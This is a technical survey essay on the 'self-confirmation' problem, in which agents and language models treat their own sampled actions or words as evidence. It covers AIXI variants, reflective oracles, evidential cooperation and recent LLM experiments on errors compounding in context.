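Adding a third universe with both probabilities right would fix this. Universes 2 and 3 predict the pulls equally well, so the pulls don't affect the odds between them, while the payouts favor universe 3 by 0.08 nats a round. Even if universe 3's prior is a million times smaller than universe 2's, it will typically catch up after about 170 rounds. This is the grain-of-truth condition again, but the true hypothesis must now describe the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings.

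It is hard to ensure that the list of universes an agent considers includes the true one. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent's policy depends on its prior. Adding a universe to the list can therefore change what the agent does, which may make the agent's description of that universe false.

Another fix is a prior that treats the self-model and the environment as independent. The robot lists the two self-models and the two environments separately and multiplies their probabilities, which gives four universes. A left pull raises the odds of the 0.9 self-model by the same factor in both environments, so the odds between the environments don't change. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any agent that has an independent prior and plans fully ahead behaves exactly like one that updates only on its observations. The fix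 works even if every self-model on the list is wrong.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI, which they call joint AIXI, that applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations. The prior covers every computable universe, but joint AIXI's own policy isn't computable, so no universe in the prior describes its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

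In a very simple test environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 each round, and its reward is the number it picked. Ordinary AIXI soon learns this. This environment has some prior weight $c$ and predicts every reward with certainty, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole series of rewards stays above a fixed fraction of $c$. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. In infinitely many rounds of that sequence, joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability at least a fixed distance below 1.

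The result comes from a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting every second bit of a sequence when each of those bits repeats the one before it. They use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the remaining bits, producing a sequence on which it fails. The failure depends on the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some of its programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions.

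Neither result shows how well joint AIXI would learn in practice. Its own policy may never produce the damaging actions, so it might learn well without rescaling. The positive result gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter left open whether it extends to environments that involve chance.

### Borrowing the agent's own forecasts

Reflective oracles allow an agent to include itself among its own hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if that program consults the same oracle. To avoid contradictions, it sometimes answers at random. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the program's chance of outputting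 1 exactly one half.

If AIXI's hypotheses can use such an oracle, AIXI can be a program of the same kind as its hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a universal predictor of this type learns any computable rule for selected bits, however the other bits arise. The rule can involve chance, as long as the other bits give no extra information about the selected ones. It is not yet known whether the ordinary predictor can do the same.

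Kusum's proof also explains when updating on one's own actions is safe. In the two-lever example, the robot's list might include a universe, with prior weight $w$, that gives payouts a probability of 0.7 and predicts each pull with the robot's own current forecast, which averages over the whole list. The robot's pulls, however odd, can't lower this universe's weight, because the universe and the list as a whole give them the same probabilities. Only the payouts can change its weight, and on average they raise it whenever the robot's payout forecast is wrong.

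A universe with prior weight $w$ on the robot's list can assign the observations at most $1/w$ times the probability that the whole list assigns them. Its average total gain in log probability over the list is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 6.9 nats for a prior weight of one in a thousand. Each round in which the robot forecasts payouts at 0.5 uses up about 0.08 nats, so there can be at most about 84 such rounds on average.

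The robot can therefore learn the payouts without a correct self-model, as long as its prior includes a universe that pairs the right environment with the robot's own forecasts of itself, however poor they are. An ordinary universal prior may lack this universe because the agent's forecasts are incomputable. The guarantee covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so it doesn't rule out false beliefs about levers the robot never pulls.

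### Self-AIXI and the swimmer

Catt and colleagues had proposed another self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps one set of weights for environments and another for its own possible policies:

$$w(\nu \mid h, a, o) \propto w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(o \mid h, a), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid h, a) \propto \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Observations update only the first set, and actions update only the second. Self-AIXI thus has the independent prior that protected the robot. It plans just one step ahead, choosing the action that would be best if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. The original proofs require the agent's true policy to be on its list of policies. Catt and colleagues gave no example in which it is, but reflective oracles provide one.

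Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that separate weights make little sense for an agent that is part of the world. He proposes an agent that also plans one step ahead, but uses a reflective oracle and a single set of weights over whole universes. One advantage is that this agent can learn that its actions sometimes go wrong. Suppose AIXI controls a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

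A robot that updates on its recorded actions can do better. Suppose it compares the hypothesis that radiation spoils 30% of its actions in a room with the hypothesis that radiation spoils only 1%. If three of its first ten actions there go wrong, the odds on the first hypothesis rise by a factor of about 2,400. These actions are evidence about the radiation because the radiation helped determine them and the robot's beliefs and policy did not settle them in advance. A robot that never updates on its actions could use this evidence only if it recorded what its arm did as an observation.

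The choice between one set of weights and two matters less if the agent has a reflective oracle. Wyeth shows that each prior then includes the other as a single hypothesis, so the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can learn that it is part of the world, and Wyeth's agent can learn that it isn't, though how long this takes depends on their priors.

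An agent that predicts its future actions may distrust itself. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. The agent will jump in only if it believes it is more than 90% likely to choose to swim. Otherwise it stays on the shore and never learns what it would have chosen, so its beliefs about its own character are in a self-confirming equilibrium.

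Updating on its choices could make this worse. Suppose the agent thinks it is either bold, in which case it jumps half the time and swims, or timid, in which case it jumps one time in ten and sinks. Each day it stays on the shore, it multiplies its odds of being timid by 1.8. But it stayed because of a calculation that would have come out the same whether it was bold or timid. An agent that planned every step in advance would jump and swim, but it could not foresee that radiation might spoil its plans.

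Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem. His theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, an agent will do nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own one-step rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent correctly values actions it would not take, but the agent can undervalue them. The swimmer, for example, may be certain that it will follow its rule, but if the rule keeps it ashore, it can't infer from this certainty what it would do in the water. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof but doubts that the theorem is true as it stands.

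### Never counting actions

Ortega rejects updating on one's own actions altogether. His 2026 paper extends the Bayesian control rule to a universal prior, in which each hypothesis is a program that generates both actions and observations. He supports the rule with the earlier case of two hypotheses that differ only in the actions they predict.

In that case, updating on an action harms the agent's behaviour. Ortega's agent chooses by drawing from the actions that its programs predict. If one program goes left 90% of the time and the other 50%, and both start with probability 1/2, the agent goes left with probability 0.70. If it goes left and updates on that, the probability of going left again rises to 0.76. Eventually it would, by chance, come to act like one program or the other, much as the gardening program did. Its predictions about the world would not get worse, because both programs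 make the same ones. The argument is therefore strong against agents that act on predictions of their own behaviour, but weaker against an agent that predicts only the world's responses and plans from those.

Ortega's agent does not count its own actions as evidence. Two programs can therefore fit everything it has observed equally well and still recommend different actions, and its own attempts can never distinguish between them. The agent has to learn how to act by watching, so in Ortega's setup some of the actions come from the world as demonstrations.

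For example, suppose a program and an expert complete a long series of forms. For the last field of each form, a coin decides which of them fills it in. The program settles its answer probabilities before it learns how the coin fell. If the expert fills in the field, the program sees the answer and updates on it. If the program fills it in, its answer doesn't count as evidence. Let $D_t$ be the divergence between the expert's answer probabilities and the program's on the $t$-th field that the program completes, $\rho$ the chance that the coin picks the program, and $w(\mu)$ the prior weight of the program that describes the real world. Ortega proves that

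$$\sum_t E[D_t] \le \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The universal prior has to predict the expert's answers, so its total error on them is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Since the coin is independent of the answer, the program is on average just as accurate on the fields it completes itself. If the world takes 100 bits to describe and the coin is fair, the bound is 69 nats. If the expert also has one definite answer for every field, the program will disagree with the expert at most 69 times on average, however many forms there are. If the program completes nine fields in ten instead of half, the limit rises to 624.

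The guarantee fails if the coin isn't independent of the answers, for example because the expert takes all the easy fields. It can also fail if the program can tell which fields it will have to complete, because what it learned from the other fields may not carry over to those. The guarantee is only that the program does what the expert would have done. Ortega doesn't claim that his agent earns the most reward or acts safely.

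### Counting actions because similar agents act alike

Meulemans and colleagues think an agent should often treat its actions as evidence about the world, because the world contains agents like it. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, or may have reached the same solution to a problem independently. What one does is then evidence of what the other will do. The agents Meulemans and colleagues describe value an action by what it would be evidence for, as evidential decision theory recommends, and update on the action after taking it.

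The main example is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Two players each gain 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the other gains nothing. Defecting earns 1 more for any fixed move by the other player, so standard game theory recommends it. But a player who is sure the other is an exact copy can expect their moves to match, and two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

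The agent needn't be sure. Suppose it gives probability $\alpha$ to the other player being a copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated player who cooperates with probability $q$. Its expected gains are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,2q, \qquad \text{defect: } \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1+2q)$$

The difference is $2\alpha - 1$, so it cooperates if $\alpha$ exceeds one half, whatever $q$ is.

When the game repeats, two copies can discover that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues give both players the same prior and let them care only about the current round. The unrelated player's policy comes from the same pool as the agent's own. Suppose the agent starts with $\alpha = 0.2$, and that policies in this pool defect throughout the first one, two and three rounds with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

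| Rounds of mutual defection | Odds that the other player is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:4 | Defect |
| 1 | 1:2 | Defect |
| 2 | 5:6 | Defect |
| 3 | 5:4 | Cooperate |

Both players cooperate from the fourth round on. The odds rise because the agent sees the other player's moves matching its own. The agent's own defections don't affect the odds, since it was equally likely to defect whether or not it had a copy. If policies that defect forever had made up a quarter or more of the pool, the odds would never have passed 1:1, and the two copies would have kept defecting.

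Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria to describe such outcomes. A subjective embedded equilibrium resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, except that an agent may believe that the others would have moved differently if it had. Mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium if each player believes that the other cooperates exactly when they themselves do. The stricter embedded equilibrium takes the links between the agents as given, for instance because a designer has made them all run the same program, and requires every agent to know these links.

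Agents in a repeated game provably come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their lists of universes contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. If all the agents also share the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The proof uses reflective oracles, or a new, related construction, to meet the grain-of-truth condition.

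The first result is weaker than it seems. Outside repeated games, where agents may also be unsure of their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent can believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never changes and never learns whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove the same for agents that don't update on their own actions, so treating actions as evidence doesn't cause this weakness.

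They also argue that a universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because two copies of an agent need only one program. If that program takes 100 bits, the total prediction error is at most about 69 nats under a prior that includes this connection, and at most about 139 nats under one in which the two agents are independent. They show that, averaged over universes, the connected prior predicts at least as well as the independent one. But they weight this average by the connected prior itself, so the comparison assumes that similar agents are as common as that prior implies.

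### Where each approach loses

Ortega's rule is safest when the agent's list of universes may be missing the true one, and Meulemans and colleagues' approach gains most when other agents really do resemble it. To compare the costs, suppose a reward-seeking agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and either leaves its own actions out of its beliefs or starts with a probability of 0.6 that the other player is a copy. (Ortega's own agent imitates rather than seeking reward, but the first agent uses his update.)

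| The other player | Gain per round if the agent leaves its actions out | Gain per round if it counts them |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 1 | 2 |
| Always defects, and the agent sees this | 1 | 0 in the first round, then 1 |
| Always defects, and the agent never sees moves or gains | 1 | 0 |

An agent's mistaken belief that another player is its copy does little harm when the agent can check it, because a single mismatch proves that a player with a deterministic policy isn't a copy. Without feedback, the agent would go on cooperating with a player who always defects.

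An agent whose model leaves out its own actions can still learn to cooperate with a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent a hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. If this hypothesis has enough initial weight, the agent learns to cooperate, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. They think this hypothesis is harder to justify than the hypothesis that both players run the same program.

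An agent's action doesn't always tell it what another agent will do, even if the other is an exact copy. Suppose both players know that their shared policy is to cooperate with probability 1/2, and each tosses a separate coin. One player's move then gives no information about the other's, and the action likelihood cancels as it did in prize-or-frog. Ortega's agent is in a similar position, because it draws its actions at random from beliefs it already has. Meulemans and colleagues' players run the same deterministic calculation, and its result is uncertain under their hypotheses until they act, so learning the result tells each player what the other will do.

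The two-lever robot goes wrong because it treats its own actions as evidence while its list of possible universes lacks the right one. It sees every payout and still becomes surer of the wrong rate, whereas Ortega's update would favour the right one by 0.08 nats a round. With Kusum's kind of prior, the robot could treat its pulls as evidence and still learn the payout rate, because its list would always include the right environment paired with its own forecasts of what it will do. That prior requires a reflective oracle, which no real machine has.

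## Language models and other learned predictors that act

A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, one word or piece of a word at a time. To write, it samples a word from its own prediction, adds it to the text so far and predicts the next one. Its own words therefore become part of the context, in the same form as the words it learned from. People often know things that they don't put in their text, so a good predictor learns to treat each word as evidence of what the writer knew. The error arises when the model also treats the words it sampled itself as evidence of what their writer knew.

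Douglas and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper and, not knowing who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and people who name an author have usually checked, so the model may treat the guess as settled and add further false details.

Suppose the model considers four authors equally likely. People who name the author of a paper get it right 97% of the time, and name each of the other three 1% of the time. If the model counts its own "Maxwell" as one of their statements, it gets

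$$P(\text{Maxwell} \mid \text{"Maxwell"}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.97}{0.25 \times 0.97 + 0.75 \times 0.01} = 0.97$$

If it leaves out the likelihood of the word it drew, the probability stays at 0.25.

Ortega and colleagues write out the two updates for a text with more than one writer. Let $x_1$ be the user's question, $x_2$ the model's answer, $x_3$ the user's reply and $\theta$ whatever the people behind the training text knew. Then

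$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The model's answer still appears in the last factor of both, because the user's reply makes sense only as a reply to it. Suppose the user asks "Are you sure?", which is four times as likely if the answer is wrong. The probability of Maxwell then falls from 0.97 to 0.89 if the likelihood of $x_2$ is included, and from 0.25 to 0.08 if it is left out.

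A real language model has no explicit list of authors. It learns which words tend to follow which, so if true facts about Maxwell follow his name in its training text, it will make much the same predictions as a model with such a list. Ortega and colleagues expect the most harm when the context is ambiguous and the model can't find out more. They also warn against adding a model's output to the text it later learns from, since this would only confirm its mistakes.

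### Factual and counterfactual teaching

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model differently on what it observes and on what it does. In each training session, an expert knows the fact that is hidden from the model.

- For observations, the model predicts what the world will return, sees the result, and incurs a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that result. They call this factual teaching.
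- For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. Its own action goes into the record and affects what happens next. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model incurs a loss of $-\log p$ for the probability it gave to the expert's action. They call this counterfactual teaching.

Suppose Hertz wrote the paper and the model samples "Maxwell". The expert would have written "Hertz", so the model is penalized for giving "Hertz" a probability of only 0.25. "Maxwell" stays in the text, and the expert continues from there, perhaps with a correction. Over many papers, the expert corrects the model's "Maxwell" three times in four, so the model learns that its own "Maxwell" is right a quarter of the time.

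This works because the model draws its actions without knowing $\theta$, so in the training sessions they carry no information about $\theta$ beyond what the history already contains. The action probabilities that minimise the average loss are

$$f(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid do(a_{1:t-1}), o_{1:t-1})\,P(a_t \mid \theta, h_t)$$

The Bayesian control rule would act with these same probabilities, but the model learns them through ordinary training, without having to represent $\theta$.

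Recordings of experts can't replace a live expert. Suppose a recording begins with somebody naming Hertz, but the model draws "Maxwell". The recording doesn't contain what that person would have written after "Maxwell". A trainer could switch to a recording that begins with "Maxwell", but its writer chose that name because Maxwell was the author, so the model would learn the figure of 97% again. More recordings would only make its estimate of that figure more precise. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem, and thought that any solution would need assumptions about what the experts knew.

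DAgger, an older algorithm, also asks an expert what to do in situations that the learner's own actions have led to. It is meant to help a learner that has drifted into situations the recordings don't cover, so better imitators need it less. But when experts have information that the learner lacks, even a perfect imitator needs this correction.

In a conversation, the same word can come from the user or the model, and the model has to learn both cases. Three words with two possible values each make 8 histories, or 64 if each word can come from either the user or the model. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, but the model can learn to give the two kinds of text different weight as evidence only through training.

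### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that a model can also lose the error without an expert, by acting, seeing the real results and training on them. Let $\pi_E(a \mid \theta)$ be the expert's policy and $P(a)$ the overall frequency of action $a$. From recordings that omit $\theta$, the model learns to predict result $o$ with probability

$$\sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)\,\frac{\pi_E(a \mid \theta)}{P(a)}$$

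When the model acts, its choice is independent of $\theta$, so the real probability is

$$\sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

A model that trains on data from its own actions will learn the distribution of outcomes that follow when it chooses the actions itself. For example, suppose an expert trader buys a stock only when it is about to rise. A model trained on the trader's records predicts a profit whenever it buys, but if the stock is as likely to fall as to rise when the model buys, the model will profit only half the time. After retraining on its own trades, it predicts that it will profit half the time.

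The proof assumes that each trial has a fresh hidden state and a true report of what happened. Retraining only on generated text meets neither condition, so Ortega and colleagues' warning is consistent with this result.

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to play a padlock game. The lock has 15 two-way switches, and the player flips one per turn until the switches match a code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five are random. The experts in the training games know the whole code and need at most 15 flips, so the model learns that the lock opens once an expert has set the last five switches.

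The model can't know those five digits, but after flipping the switches itself, it predicted success far too confidently. The researchers measured this by the divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities:

| Training | Delusion, in nats | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

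A delusion of 1.39 nats is equivalent to being certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Retraining removed most of the delusion but hardly improved play, because a player with an accurate estimate of its chances still has to guess. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random games for the same number of steps almost never opened the lock.

### Expecting one's future moves to be a weaker player's

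Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure that can occur without hidden facts about the world. A Decision Transformer learns to predict recorded games together with their results. To make it play, a user sets the result to "won" and takes the moves it predicts. This can fail because the model predicts how the recorded players won, and they may have played worse than it will.

In their three-cards game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. These players win with three diamonds in 1/8 of games and after starting with a heart in 1/4, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model told that it will win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does,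 it always plays two more diamonds, because every recorded winner who started that way did.

The model undervalues the diamond, as if a random player were going to finish the game. The swimmer who stayed on the shore made a similar mistake about what it would do in the water. By contrast, the model that guessed "Maxwell" was wrong about a fact that was settled before it wrote anything.

Retraining helps here too. If the model keeps the games it won and learns from those, the odds on starting with a diamond double each time:

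| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model told that it will win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on a best possible policy if the original players tried each move at least some of the time. The proof covers any game of fixed length with finitely many states and moves and a single win-or-lose result at the end.

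They also tested it on noughts and crosses. A model with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against a random opponent and retrained on 10,000 of its own games at a time. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. The mismatch between its play and its predictions of how players in general would play did not fall steadily, but their theorem guarantees that only in the limit.

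Ortega and colleagues point out that telling a model what result to expect can also cause the self-confirmation error. Suppose traders choose at random between a savings account that earns 1 and a gamble that earns 10 if the market rises and loses 10 if it falls. A model trained on their records and told that it will earn 10 always gambles, and infers that the market will rise. But whoever chose that target knew nothing about the market, so the target is no evidence that the market will rise.

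### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to later work. Since then, several groups have measured how earlier text in the context harms such models, but this harm can have causes other than self-confirmation. A model may copy patterns from its context without drawing conclusions from them. It may have learned to stay consistent, because people usually stand by what they have written. Mistakes may also accumulate, as when one wrong sum makes every later total wrong.

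In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on, so the decline was not simply due to earlier errors carrying over into the total.

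They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long contexts better but were no less sensitive to errors in them.

The wrong totals are evidence about how careful the writer is, but not about the numbers, which the model can look up. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the writer being careful and making a mistake in 1% of turns, and 0.01 to the writer being careless and making a mistake in half of them. It predicts a mistake with probability 0.015. This rises to 0.17 after one mistake and 0.48 after two. If the model samples its answers from these predictions and treats its own mistakes as evidence that the writer is careless, it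 makes the self-confirmation error.

But this can't be the whole explanation. A model that samples from its own predictions behaves like the gardening program, whose belief was a martingale. Its average error rate over many runs would stay at 1.5%, though a few runs would go very badly. The average can only get worse if there is another source of mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic that the model's predictions don't allow for. These slips are real evidence that the model is unreliable, but when the model acts on that evidence, it makes more of them. Copying would also fit the results. Sinha and colleagues connect the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

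Models trained to reason before answering did much better. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards for correct answers makes a model less likely to continue patterns in its context. They also note that the context no longer includes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work through each turn from scratch. For models without this training, removing old turns from the context helped, while telling them to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

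### Wrong drafts and the pull of a pattern

Reasoning helps less when the model has to read the mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. These are some of the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, chosen because strong open models sometimes solved them and sometimes failed:

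| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% |

The strongest models lost little, but within a family, size did not reliably predict how much a model lost. The larger GPT-OSS model lost less than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 model lost more.

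The drafts for each task came from a fixed set of three open models, so most of the models were reading another model's draft. Treating that draft as evidence isn't necessarily an error. But accuracy also fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. A reasoner that accepted this statement would give the draft's answer a lower probability than before, so misplaced trust poorly explains the remaining drop.

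Copying from an earlier draft is a better explanation. Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and measured how similar two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other. When the models were shown a wrong draft, their new solutions were closer to it than solutions written without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

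Some models recovered when they recognised the mistake themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover even then. Cheng and colleagues then trained that model to start over after rejecting a draft. On one set of problems, where it had scored 51.9% without any draft, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. On another set, accuracy with a wrong draft rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The model also became worse at using correct drafts.

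### Conversations that reveal a task bit by bit

A guess about something the user hasn't mentioned yet is closer to the Maxwell case. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt. Across six tasks, the fifteen models tested performed an average of 39% worse in this setting than when they got the whole instruction at once.

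When their instructions were incomplete, the models often filled the gaps with assumptions, answered too early and then relied on that answer. Their best results were only slightly worse than with complete instructions, but the difference between their best and worst results was much larger. A model that treats its own guesses as facts would show this pattern, because its results would depend on whether an early guess was right. But a model that builds on a wrong guess without becoming more confident in it would show the same pattern.

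*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the problem to models misunderstanding what users want. These accounts are compatible, since a model can misunderstand a request at first and then mistake its own interpretation for something the user said.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models' own earlier replies cause their scores to drop when an instruction is revealed in pieces. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the drop ranged from 0.14 (Luna) to 0.22 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Longer neutral text worked equally well, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

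This small average conceals large effects in both directions:

| Conversations | Change in score without the model's earlier replies |
|---|---|
| All | +0.03 |
| Choosing and calling software functions | +0.22 |
| Writing code | −0.13 |
| All tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 only | −0.15 |

Earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses, so the average understates the harm from the bad guesses. In pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model may do better or worse whenever it answers again. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues also had the model answer again with its history unchanged. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.36 more than this did. They had picked conversations that had gone badly, so this figure doesn't apply to conversations in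 general.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations. Another model judged that 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 carried over something harmful from an earlier reply. In one example, a setting for one data-analysis method ended up in the code for another. The errors closest to the Maxwell case, in which a later reply repeated a false fact, accounted for 27 replies (3.7%).

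Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carryover in any of them. This shows that length alone didn't cause the problem. It doesn't show whether the model had treated the false fact as true or just copied it, because removing the fact would stop the model from repeating it in either case.

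Training can close much of the gap between the two kinds of conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used one copy of a model as a teacher that sees the whole instruction and another as a student that sees it in pieces. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that received instructions in pieces reached 92% to 100% of their performance with complete instructions. The method resembles counterfactual teaching, because the teacher has information that the student hasn't yet received. It could also correct other faults, such as answering too early, so its success doesn't identify the cause of the gap.

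### Whether it matters whose words they are

A model that makes the self-confirmation error will trust its own words as much as an informed writer's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests how models respond to advice after answering a question. They changed their answer 33.2% of the time when the prompt hid their first answer and 17.2% when the prompt showed it. Seeing the answer gave them no new information about the question, since they still had the knowledge they had used to produce it. This is among the most direct evidence that a model's own choice can affect its later judgement.

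Models changed the initial answer 74.5% of the time in a condition called "Answer Wrong", compared with 8.8% when the prompt only showed that answer, so simple copying does not seem to explain the results. A learned tendency to stay consistent could still explain them.

Models may even trust their own words more than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct a mistake in their own output with how often they correct one presented as external. They corrected their own less often, by an average of 64.5%, and by 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper calls this shortfall a blind spot. The self-confirmation error alone would not produce it, because a model that reads its own words as an informed writer's should give them the same weight as external text. The paper attributes the blind spot to models being trained on few examples of writers correcting themselves.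 Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake made corrections more likely.

These results suggest that labels have limited value. Chat systems already mark the model's turns as its own, and the problems persist. Models were more likely to correct a mistake when it was presented as coming from an outside source, but labeling a draft as wrong didn't stop it from influencing the next attempt. A label could also mark a choice as the model's guess, which is the information an agent needs to leave that choice out of its update.

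### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The following experiment would distinguish between the explanations. A sealed file names Lisbon, Oslo, Tokyo or Lima with equal probability. A researcher asks the model to guess the city, and it writes "Lisbon". The researcher then asks for the probability that a visitor to the city in the file would pay in euros. Of the four, only Lisbon uses the euro, so the right answer is still 25%.

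Two variations are needed. In one, a four-sided die picks "Lisbon" in place of the model's own choice, and the prompt says so. In the other, the model guesses which city a draw will pick tomorrow. People who name the city in a file have often read the file, but nobody knows the result of tomorrow's draw. Even a model that mistook its guess for a person's statement would therefore have no reason to trust the guess.

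| Explanation | Model guesses what is in the file | Die picks the city | Model guesses tomorrow's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirmation error | Above 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Copying or association | Above 25% | Above 25% | Above 25% |
| Staying consistent | Above 25% | 25% | Above 25% |
| Accumulation of mistakes | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If accumulation is the cause, there should be no change, because the question about euros doesn't require the model to build on its guess. If several causes operate together, the differences between the columns give an estimate of how much each contributes. The self-confirmation error should also be larger for things that writers in the training text usually know. A model's guess about who wrote a paper should therefore raise its confidence more than its guess about a stranger's favourite colour, even if it started with the same probability for both.
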